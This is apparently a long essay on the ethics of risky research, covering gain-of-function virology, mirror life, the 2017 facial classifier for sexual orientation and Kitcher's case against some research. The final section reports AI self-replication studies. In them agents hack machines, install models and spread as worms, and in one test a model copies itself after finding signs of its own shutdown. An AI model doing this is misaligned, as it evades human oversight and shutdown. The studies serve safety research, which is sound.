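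Scientists estimated the risk by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker would catch an enhanced virus, the chance that this infection would start a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year of work in one laboratory. Fouchier replied that research like his should cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates were too far apart to settle the dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident records from many laboratories, while Fouchier accounted for the particular precautions in his own.

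Nobody has traced a pandemic to the ferret experiments, but this does little to show whether they are safe, because both sides of the debate would have expected a decade without one. If each laboratory had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic each year, ten laboratories could work for ten years and still have a 90% chance of causing none.

The Covid-19 pandemic increased concern about laboratory accidents, although people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. In 2025 President Trump ordered research agencies to suspend or review work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the rules that followed, the agencies suspended 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat.

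Those rules appeared in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more transmissible and reviving an extinct one. If a project might have such an outcome, an independent body must review it to make sure it stays outside the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded research, though officials are considering how to control it.

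The policy's opening section describes some research as unacceptable "in any circumstance". Yet according to a footnote to the definition, a project's contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against its possible harms, so it is unclear whether the seven outcomes rule a project out or are considerations that can be outweighed. Earlier American policies relied partly on lists of pathogens, while this one leaves scientists to judge the risk for themselves. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, thinks that it could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

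Restrictions have also reached beyond the laboratory. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) describes a research network that is no longer allowed to look for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers say the ban conflicts with the network's mission. Finding a virus that already exists differs from making a new one, although collecting samples can also expose people to infection.

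### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural organisms build their DNA and proteins almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made from the opposite forms. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that such organisms are still hypothetical, but that individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines.

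Scientists worry that immune systems and natural predators, which evolved to deal with ordinary molecules, might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes them as writing that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called for a moratorium on making such organisms. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had once worked towards mirror life, and they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria.

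They estimated the danger from what biologists know about immunity and ecology. No later evidence has confirmed or refuted their estimate, and if a moratorium succeeds, nobody will ever test it directly. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, for example by checking how immune cells respond to harmless mirror molecules. But they have no equivalent of the polyoma experiment to show whether a whole mirror bacterium could spread.

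Funders have acted faster than legislators. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The July 2026 American policy classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot support it. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating them.

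The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise American policymakers to begin work on legislation and treaties alongside quicker measures, because laws and treaties take so long. There is probably time for both, since the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that mirror life was not yet feasible and that some scientists thought it more than ten years away.

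This moratorium should block little useful research as long as it covers only living mirror organisms. In a brief quoted by the United Nations University (UNU), scientific advisers to the United Nations consider the risks of mirror molecules low. But better tools for making large mirror molecules also bring a mirror cell closer. Participants in a workshop at the US National Academies therefore discussed how to govern the technical milestones on the way to a mirror bacterium. Stopping at an earlier milestone would be safer but would also block more useful chemistry.

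### Precaution on both sides

The case against building mirror life rests on the precautionary principle that when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm, people should act to prevent that harm without waiting for proof. The case therefore does not depend on showing that disaster is likely. Governments endorsed a version of this principle for environmental policy in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The argument is especially persuasive when proof would come only from the harm itself, as it would if someone released a mirror bacterium to see what happened.

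The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has developed at length, is that inaction can also be catastrophic. If we had to avoid everything that might lead to disaster, we could neither study dangerous viruses nor refuse to study them, since ignorance might leave us defenceless in the next pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology raised a practical version of this objection to the 2026 policy, warning that shutting down broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

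The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower principle that avoids the contradiction. Under this principle, people should guard against the worst outcome only if that outcome is realistic and unacceptable, they have no reliable probabilities, and they would give up little by playing safe. Mirror life fits these conditions fairly well, because most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, not living mirror cells. Recombinant DNA did not fit them in 1974. Precaution justified at most a pause in that research, because abandoning it permanently would have meant giving up insulin-making bacteria and much of modern biology.

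The H5N1 case is harder to decide because opponents and supporters of the ferret experiments both fear a pandemic. Opponents fear that the experiments will cause one, while supporters fear that a natural one will kill more people without them. Precaution therefore favors neither side, and one has to compare probabilities, however poor the estimates are. The suspension of tuberculosis projects has a weaker justification, since it is difficult to see what unacceptable outcome most of them could have caused.

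### What scientists avoid without a ban

Counting suspended projects misses research that nobody proposes. For *Forbidden knowledge*, the sociologist Joanna Kempner and two colleagues approached 95 academics at leading American universities and in drug and alcohol research, and Kempner interviewed 41 of them in 2002 and 2003. Of those interviewed, 39% said that they or their colleagues had decided against pursuing or publishing research because it contradicted the accepted views of their discipline.

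The constraint the interviewed researchers mentioned most often was the expectation of trouble. One microbiologist avoided work on primates for fear of violent activists. An addiction researcher said that paying cocaine users to stay clean worked very well, but that his group avoided studying it because the public would probably object. He asked the interviewer to imagine the story on the front page of the local paper.

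The interviews also show that scientists hold their principles about free inquiry loosely. Twenty-eight of the 41 scientists agreed that scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical and social implications. But 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study, so at least ten agreed with both.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied the aftermath of a political attack that formally failed. In 2003 a congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. Later that year a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a much longer list, which named 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed all their grants and defended every one, and nobody lost funding.

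Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then sent a survey to all 162 people the controversy had affected. Of the 82 who replied, 51% had since removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from grant applications, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. Four people had changed their careers, one of them by moving to another country. About 10% said that the attack had strengthened their commitment to the research, but they also censored themselves.

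These figures may overstate the effect, because half the researchers did not reply and those who suffered most may have been more likely to answer. There was also no comparison group. Still, about one in six respondents said they had given up research after an attack that cancelled nothing. A vague rule backed by a five-year loss of funding might well deter more people, which gives some support to Gronvall's fear about the 2026 policy. It is less certain how AI researchers would react. They often work for companies and do not depend on public grants, and only one of the 41 academics in the earlier study was a computer scientist.

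### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1974 only a small community could do the experiments that worried Berg, and a letter in three journals could reach most of them. Few companies can train the most capable AI models today, so an agreement among them is at least conceivable. But they compete for customers, as the insulin teams did, and those teams did not always follow the rules. Many more people can modify a model whose weights are public. Any of them can act alone, which creates the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic person decides for everyone. A pause on mirror life would be easier, because apparently nobody is building it and no industry depends on it.

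Unlike a virus, which can spread without anyone's help, most AI models run only where someone chooses to run them. But AI is harder to contain in other ways. A thief need only copy a model's weights, whereas growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment. Publishing even a harmless-looking experiment can affect later models because, as *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* points out, code that researchers post online may end up in their training data.

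Physical containment also works differently in AI research. Biologists know the main ways a microbe can leave a laboratory, such as through the air or on a worker's clothes, and they can design barriers against each. AI researchers can isolate a test computer from the internet, which is a real and often cheap barrier. But an AI agent that has learned to break into computers may look for weaknesses in its containment, which a microbe does not do. The tests that reached real systems in 2026 showed that testers cannot take isolation for granted.

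The comparison is weakest on safer substitutes. Recombinant DNA researchers could use a laboratory strain of *E. coli* or a synthetic gene and still learn most of what they wanted to know. AI researchers can sometimes do something similar, for example by testing a method in a simple simulated world or by teaching a small model a harmless skill that resembles a dangerous one. These substitutes work for studying how training shapes behaviour, but not for finding out whether a particular large model can hack into a power company, because a small model may fail at tasks the large one can do.

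Even a reassuring safety result would not stay valid for as long in AI as in biology. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists found safe in the 1970s was much the same organism ten years later, so they could relax the rules and leave them relaxed. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and tests on the old model will not show what the new one can do.

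## Predicting sexual orientation from faces

The biologists who paused their work mostly feared that an organism would escape. Research can also endanger people by showing others how to identify them. In September 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University announced that software could distinguish gay people from straight people in ordinary photographs more accurately than human judges could. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published their study in 2018. The broadcaster KQED reported that two American gay rights groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called it "junk science". Other critics considered it dangerous. Both criticisms could be right, because police can act on the software's results even if the software doesn't work.

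### How the classifier worked

Wang and Kosinski collected 130,741 public photos from an American dating website and kept those that showed a single face clearly. This left 35,326 photos of 14,776 people, all of them white, with gay and straight people of each sex in roughly equal numbers.

Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had already trained to recognise the same person in different photos. It converts a face into a list of about 4,000 numbers. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict from these numbers whether someone was gay, then tested it on photos they had held back.

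Their accuracy figures measure how often the model gives the gay person the higher score when it compares one gay and one straight person of the same sex. Random guessing would give 50%. With one photo of each person, the model scored 81% for men and 71% for women. With five photos, it scored 91% and 83%. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) reports that human judges scored 61% and 54%.

A second model used only the shape and position of facial features, and it scored 75% for men and 63% for women from the outline of the face alone. Wang and Kosinski also reported that gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine than straight women's. They linked this to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

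Kosinski and Wang have described the purpose of their study inconsistently. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, quote the paper as aiming to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". But in *Author Note*, a defence last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang say that the study is not about those origins and present it as a warning about privacy. The distinction matters morally because the aim of warning people can justify publishing a privacy risk without justifying speculation about hormones.

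### What 91% means for one person

Picking the gay person out of a pair is much easier than finding gay people in a crowd, because exactly one of the two is known to be gay. Gay people are a small minority in most populations, so even a good test produces many false alarms.

Gelman and colleagues imagine a population in which 4% of people are gay and a tool that classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people correctly. Among 1,000 people, the tool would flag 36 of the 40 who are gay, but also 96 of the 960 who are straight. Only 36 of the 132 flagged people, or 27%, would be gay. In general,

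P(gay | flagged) = *pα* / (*pα* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*))

where *p* is the proportion of people who are gay, *α* is the chance that the tool classifies a gay person correctly, and *β* is the chance that it classifies a straight person correctly. Even if the tool caught every gay person, it would have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly before half of those it flagged were gay.

This example overstates the tool's accuracy, because 90% on pairs is easier to reach than 90% on individuals. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, the single-photo result of 81% corresponds to classifying about 73% of each group correctly. Kosinski and Wang assume that 7% of men are gay. Among 1,000 men, the tool would then flag about 51 gay men and 249 straight men as gay, so about five out of six of those it flagged would be straight.

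Kosinski and Wang reply that anyone using such a tool can focus on the men with the highest scores. In their example, which assumes a pair score of 91%, 47 of the top 100 men are gay, 23 of the top 30, and nine of the top 10. Ten men chosen at random would include fewer than one gay man on average. This reply is good and alarming, because a blackmailer who wants only a few victims doesn't care about missing most gay men. False alarms don't make the tool harmless either, since the 53 straight men among the top 100 would also be in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

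These numbers hold only if the tool works as well on other photos as it did on the dating profiles. Wang and Kosinski tried to check this with pictures from Facebook and reported similar accuracy, though Gelman and colleagues describe the result as weaker. The gay men in that sample had liked pages such as "I love being gay", so they were not hiding their orientation. Nobody knows how well the method would work on people who are hiding it, who most need protection.

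### Faces or photographs

The classifier may have picked up how people present themselves rather than the structure of their faces. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did, and gay people of both sexes wore glasses more often than straight people. For a pair of women, one straight and one lesbian, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and choosing at random if both or neither do, is right 63% of the time. Adding six yes-or-no questions, on topics such as hair length and working outdoors, raised accuracy to 70%, compared with the neural network's 71% from one photo.

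They also offered simpler explanations for the differences that Wang and Kosinski attributed to hormones. Young gay men had less facial hair than young straight men, but gay men in their forties had as much as straight men of that age, which suggests the difference was a matter of fashion. Straight men were slightly more likely to describe themselves as tanned, but they were also more likely to work outdoors. Camera angle can also change the apparent shape of a face. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and the critics suspected that straight men tend to take selfies from that angle.

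Later studies supported only part of this critique. Leuner repeated the work for a master's thesis, using 20,910 dating photos from people of various races and countries. His neural-network model scored 68% for men and 77% for women. The angle of the head did not correlate with sexual orientation, which counts against the selfie explanation, and the models still worked after he controlled for glasses and facial hair. But a model that used heavily blurred photos, with little left except the main colours of the face and its surroundings, scored 63% and 72%, which bone structure can hardly explain.

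Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked dating photos until only a thin border of background remained. The border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers for the overall brightness of red, green and blue. So some of the signal does not come from the face. None of these studies rules out a contribution from facial structure. Ruling it out would require photos taken under standard conditions.

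An anonymous reanalysis casts doubt on the original accuracy figures. According to *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on Gelman's blog, all the scores fell below 57% when someone reshuffled the shared data and reran the code. Gelman had not checked this work. Kosinski and Wang had added a little random noise to the shared data to protect the participants, but they expected it to make only a minimal difference. The discrepancy needs an explanation, but Leuner and Dawei Wang both found a signal in other data.

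The critique is a strong objection to the claim about hormones but a weaker one to the warning about privacy, which depends less on whether the signal comes from bone structure or eyeshadow. Kosinski and Wang point out that people make many choices about their appearance without thinking, and might have to change how they live to avoid revealing their orientation.

### What newer models can do

Researchers have since moved from single faces to whole collections of photos. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a test of how well AI agents can infer 12 private attributes, including health and psychological traits, using 2,510 images from 251 people. Someone who is careful about each photo may still reveal a lot through patterns across them. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes evidence that vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can infer people's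 location, lifestyle and economic status from harmless-looking images. These are general-purpose models, so a snoop no longer has to collect thousands of labelled faces and train a classifier.

Companies have responded by training their models to refuse some of these requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested two older image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, on AI-generated faces. Both consistently refused to say whether the person in a picture was gay. When shown two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, essentially the question Wang and Kosinski had used, the models refused more than 90% of the time.

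Yet the Google model almost always complied when asked to make a face look gay or straight, and the OpenAI model complied about three-quarters of the time. Separate classifiers could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88% accuracy. The original faces were not of real people, so this result reflects the models' stereotypes and not how gay people look. It also doesn't show how accurate the models would be if they answered the questions they refused. To find out, someone would have to remove the safeguard and repeat something close to the 2017 study.

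### Exposing a danger that already exists

In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, Kosinski (2017) wrote, "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it." He argued that governments and companies already used facial recognition and knew it could reveal sensitive traits, but that the public, policymakers and scientists apparently did not know this. Wang and Kosinski had used public data and standard tools, so they thought they had given no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy.

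AI researchers who publish alarming demonstrations as warnings often rely on this defence, which combines the replaceability argument with a claim about the value of information. It has a fairly good precedent in a 2013 paper by Kosinski, which showed that Facebook "Likes" could reveal intimate traits. Likes were then public by default, and Kosinski and Wang say Facebook changed this within weeks.

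But the people who might exploit a danger may not know how serious it is. Kosinski and Wang cite patents and press reports about commercial and state face-reading as evidence that companies and governments already knew. A peer-reviewed accuracy of 91% is much better evidence that a method works than a patent, which shows only that someone hopes it will, and it could persuade a sceptical police chief to try the method. Todorov, one of the critics who ran the survey, worried that even talking about such methods might encourage repressive governments to use them. Leuner adds that believing a government can do this is enough to frighten people. He still ran his replication because he thought people needed to know whether their photos revealed their sexual orientation.

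The warning may also have been less new to gay people than its authors supposed. A critic who had raised the dangers with one of those authors objected, in a comment under *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, that queer artists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already been studying the problem.

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. Kosinski and Wang doubt that any law or technology can guarantee privacy, and conclude that gay people's safety depends on the tolerance of the societies they live in. Dawei Wang found that masking and blurring photos do not reliably hide sexual orientation, and wants companies and governments to take over responsibility for protecting people. A gay man in a hostile country can therefore do little except remove his pictures, some of which other people may have posted. Regulators and websites can do more, so the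 defence is strongest when the warning is addressed to them, though it is weakest where the government is itself the threat.

### Kitcher's argument for leaving questions alone

Twenty years before the face study, Kitcher published an argument that some research on disadvantaged groups is wrong even if the methods harm no participant. He restated it in 2001 in the book that opens with *Unacceptable Images*. He had in mind studies of whether women or racial minorities are naturally less suited to certain roles. The argument runs roughly as follows:

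1. Members of some group have worse lives than other people, partly because most people once believed them naturally inferior. Society has officially dropped this belief, but traces of it survive.
2. If new evidence appears to support the old belief, it will regain ground and the group's lives will get worse. If the evidence appears to refute it, little will improve.
3. The question is difficult, so the evidence will probably be indecisive.
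4. People are so inclined towards the old belief that they will treat indecisive evidence as near proof.
5. Nobody should undertake something that they can expect to make the lives of the worst-off even worse.

Researchers should therefore leave such questions alone.

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of being indecisive, a 10% chance of clearly supporting a damaging belief and a 10% chance of clearly refuting it. Suppose also that reviving the belief does 100 units of harm and refuting it brings no benefit. The expected harm is 10 if people judge the evidence fairly, but 90 if they treat indecisive results as proof of the belief. Most of that harm comes from the public's bias, which researchers can foresee even if they are free of prejudice.

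Kitcher's evidence for this bias is historical. He finds a recurring pattern from nineteenth-century skull measurement to later research on the heritability of intelligence. People widely accept a claim of natural inequality until painstaking work exposes its flaws, and after a pause another version appears. He is less confident about the social effects and admits that showing them would take detailed sociological work, but he observes that books defending natural inequality usually outsell the replies.

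The weakest premise seems to be that refutations bring little relief. Society must have dropped the old belief somehow, and research that refuted it presumably helped. Kitcher replies that how much science contributed to the acceptance of disadvantaged minorities is debatable. That is fair, but it doesn't prove the premise. Fifty years of refutations may change a great deal even if a single one changes nothing.

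Kitcher denies that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin, whose work also distressed many people. He argues that the public's bias worked against them, because nearly everyone in their societies rejected their conclusions. Researchers who announce natural differences between races may face hostile colleagues, but they tell many other people what those people already suspect. Kitcher also rejects the claim that one exception would destroy the general practice of free inquiry. Scientists could abandon only those studies whose harm is clear, and give inquiry the benefit of the doubt otherwise. He also thinks the duty to protect people who are already badly off is much less controversial than any duty to seek the truth.

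A more practical objection is that abstaining changes who does the research. Kitcher will persuade the scientists who worry most about weak evidence and its effects. If they leave the field, the remaining studies will come from people who worry less, and fewer experts will be able to expose the mistakes. Kitcher himself expects people drawn to the topic to find reasons to reject his premises. His argument is therefore more convincing as advice to a whole profession than to one careful researcher, whose absence might make the evidence worse.

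### Why Kitcher opposes a ban

Kitcher does not think governments should ban the research he considers wrong, because the prejudice that makes it harmful would also make a ban backfire. If a child asked why nobody may study racial differences in intelligence, it would sound plausible to answer that everybody knows what the studies would find. Those who broke the ban could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. He expects withdrawing public funds to have much the same effect. The remaining restraint is individual conscience, and he doesn't expect much from that either.

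Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, calls this the "banning dilemma". A ban would be unnecessary if everyone accepted moral equality, and people who don't accept it will see the ban as illegitimate. She argues that the social discouragement Kitcher prefers has the same fault, because people can suspect a cover-up just as easily when they hear that respectable scientists avoid a topic as when they hear that the law forbids it. Kitcher partly concedes this when he says that even presentations like his own may be counterproductive.

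Victor infers that explicit limits deserve more consideration because they are meant to protect vulnerable groups. She asks whether the unequal effects of some research could justify restricting it under international human rights standards or Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination in employment. The philosopher Janet Kourany also argued in 2016 for tighter restrictions on research into cognitive differences between races and between the sexes. She based her case on research constraints that are already widely accepted.

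Victor is right that discouragement can backfire too, but a ban is still worse because it requires officials to decide which findings would be damaging, and they may share the prejudices Kitcher describes. The congressman who tried to cancel NIH grants in 2003 mostly targeted studies of sexual behaviour. A law that let politicians stop research for its social effects might well have stopped work that gay people needed.

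### From a damaging belief to a usable tool

The face study produced both the belief that gay people have distinctive faces and a method for picking them out. Kitcher's argument applies differently to each.

It fits the claim about hormones fairly well. The evidence was indecisive, since grooming could explain much of the pattern, and the claim resembled an old stereotype. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the claim to "sexual inversion", a discredited nineteenth-century model of homosexuality. People who already believed the stereotype could easily take 91% accuracy as proof. But it is less clear that the belief would make gay people's lives worse. The claim that hormones influence orientation does not imply that gay people are unfit for anything, and evidence that orientation is not a choice can help those who oppose attempts to "cure" it.

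Kitcher's premises about bias and indecisive evidence are not essential here, because the method can expose gay people if it works, and police who trust it when it doesn't work will arrest people more or less at random. Over-crediting the evidence still adds to the harm, but it need not come from prejudice. An official could make the ordinary statistical mistake of reading 91% accuracy on pairs of faces as 91% certainty about each suspect.

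The principle that the worst-off have the strongest claim to protection applies even more strongly here. Datta and colleagues count 66 countries that make same-sex activity a crime, and six United Nations member states that punish it with death. The people in the study were Americans who had openly stated their preferences on a dating site, but those with the most to lose lived in other countries and had not agreed to anything.

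The premise that the research offers the disadvantaged group no real benefit applies least well here. Evidence that a privacy risk is real can lead websites to change their settings, whereas telling people that their group may be naturally inferior protects nobody. Even a negative result would have had some value here, although a better method might still have succeeded.

Kitcher's objection to a ban is also weaker when the ban covers tools, because prohibiting police from scanning faces for sexual orientation does not suggest that the state is hiding an uncomfortable truth. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI systems that infer individuals' sexual orientation from biometric data, but it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A rule like this restrains only governments and companies that obey the law, so it does not stop the worst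 persecutors.

Wang and Kosinski could have given most of their warning without the claims about hormones. Little knowledge would have been lost, because dating photos could not show whether those claims were true. Leaving out the test of how accurately software predicts sexual orientation would have sacrificed more. They could have tested a trait that no government punishes, such as smoking, and shown that facial recognition software reveals more than identity. Gay people would have been safer from anyone copying the method, but website operators asked to hide their photos could have replied that nobody had shown any danger to gay people in particular.

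## Experiments on AI systems that copy themselves

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and run there without human help. A system with this ability would be harder to delete than Wang and Kosinski's face classifier, which ran only when somebody started it and which its creators could delete at any time. Researchers have tested AI systems for autonomous replication since 2023, and by 2026 some were building working examples, partly to persuade others that the danger was real.

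### Why people fear replication

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can switch it off. If the model has spread to thousands of machines that belong to other people, someone has to find and disable every copy, because any they miss may start spreading again. The British government's AI Security Institute thinks the consequences could range from a minor annoyance, like an unusually persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and may be especially difficult to reverse.

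Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, already do serious damage without AI. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites two from 2017, WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. Each relied on a fixed set of software flaws, so repairing those flaws was enough to stop it. A worm that carried an AI model could examine each new machine and work out a different attack.

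An AI system may be able to replicate itself without tending to do so. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is reassuring about AI systems that act on their own initiative, but a criminal can instruct a system to replicate. The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals than about AI getting out of control.

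### From single tasks to a complete copy

The first detailed evaluation, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), came from the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit. Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents from OpenAI and Anthropic models and gave them 12 tasks that a replicating system might need to carry out, such as setting up a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that their tests could not rule out replication by near-future agents.

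In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 downloadable models could copy themselves without being told what steps to take. An attempt succeeded only if it produced a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original. Each model had ten attempts, and 11 models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

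These systems already had access to the machine that received the copy, so they did not have to break into it or pay for it. The rest was mostly routine administration, such as moving files, installing missing software and working through error messages. The result was still informative, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that stronger models failed many of the sub-tasks involved. Pan and colleagues suspected that much of the difference came from the software connecting a model to its tools, which would mean the companies' tests had underestimated their models. The companies had not described their software in enough detail for anyone to check.

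The Fudan team also tested whether a system would copy itself without being told to. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself. Because the researchers set up these conditions deliberately, the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The British institute again divided replication into parts in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), which has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, setting up a copy, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replication. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, but the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families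 of tasks.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts would pass about half the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. If replication required five such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, that model would have about a one in 600,000 chance of completing all five. An agent that could keep retrying each task would do far better, so the score is compatible with very different levels of danger.

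### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the two halves of the process by telling each agent to break into a particular machine and set up a working AI model there. Each target had one simple, deliberate flaw. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments and counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions.

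Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse the task, or 81%. Counting its four refusals as failures lowers the figure to about 72%. OpenAI's models improved from 0% to 33% over a similar period, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

These models installed Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private. The Decoder, a technology news site, says the researchers simulated replication in these cases. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can install someone else's model on a machine it has broken into. That skill is alarming, but it does not mean that Claude can escape from Anthropic.

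Qwen models have copied themselves in experiments. One that runs on a single data-centre chip succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Researchers also started this model once on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. In under three hours, copies of it had taken over machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, each of which had a different security flaw. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

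A larger Qwen model was less reliable over repeated copying. It succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, even though the researchers started each later step from a copy that worked. These low rates need not prevent a worm from spreading. A copy that succeeds in 6% of its attempts needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce another, and an attacker using stolen computers loses little when an attempt fails.

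The agents would find it harder to copy themselves outside the laboratory. Ordinary companies have defences that the test machines lacked, and few machines on the internet have chips powerful enough to run these models. The agents were also given their target, so the experiment did not test whether they could find suitable ones, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main real-world bottleneck.

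A month later, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions described a worm that chose its own targets within a sealed network of 33 virtual machines. They had given the machines flaws that are common in company networks. In 15 week-long trials, the worm took control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. It used the more powerful machines to run its AI model and the weaker ones to extend its reach. It also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

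### Copying without a data centre

These worms still needed some machines with powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models could be months away from replicating across cheap internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes.

In the first of three main experiments, a model with nine billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the second, the researchers themselves divided a model with 26 billion weights among 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and was far too small to hold the model on its own, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second,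 so a reply of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes.

The third experiment used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. An agent had to find the other machines, copy files to them and set up a working AI model on each. Among the downloadable models, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models kept improving at the same rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

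Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. The researchers' own software had started the agents, which had been instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from a reporter at *The Register*, a technology news site.

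Some of this criticism is unfair. A test of ability has to tell the agent what to do, and Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged that leaving the machines open made their result an upper bound. A more serious problem is that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small for it. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the model that GLM-5.2 installed on those devices had only eight billion weights. People fear replication because there would be no single point at which to stop it, but switching off the server would have ended this outbreak.

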